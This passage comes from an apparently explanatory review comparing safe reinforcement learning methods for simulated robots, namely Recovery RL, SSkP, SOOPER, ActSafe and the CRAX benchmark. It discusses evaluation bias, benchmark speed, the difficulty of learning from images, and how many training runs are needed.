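*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* later compared Recovery RL with a newer method, SSkP, on four simulated robots. SSkP did better on three of them and about equally well on the fourth, a running robot called Cheetah. The paper also introduced SSkP, so this test is biased against Recovery RL, whereas the earlier one was biased in its favor. Still, the result shows that Recovery RL's lead over methods from 2020 can't be used to predict how it compares with those from 2025.

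SOOPER and ActSafe still seem to lack independent tests. The closest substitute is *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which compares seven safe learning methods of the kind they compete with, including CRPO and two that adjust a Lagrange multiplier. Each method was trained for 500 million steps on a new benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The benchmark runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times as fast as comparable benchmarks.

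Tomilin and colleagues found that no method was best across the tasks, which makes it harder to interpret a result that beats only one or two of them. SOOPER beats CRPO and a primal-dual method on five tasks, but some other standard method might have done better there. They also found that learning safe policies from camera images remains largely unsolved. ActSafe and SOOPER both report success with images, but ActSafe began with its warm-up, and SOOPER began with a pretrained safe policy and image encoder.

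CRAX also offers a remedy for small samples. Tomilin and colleagues found that the uncertainty in their results fell quickly up to five training runs and slowly after that, so they used ten. Most SOOPER experiments use five. Faster simulation would make it practical to run the safe policy, the unrestricted explorer and the combination many times each on the same tasks and count every violation, but the seven methods in CRAX do not yet include one that hands control to a separate safe policy.
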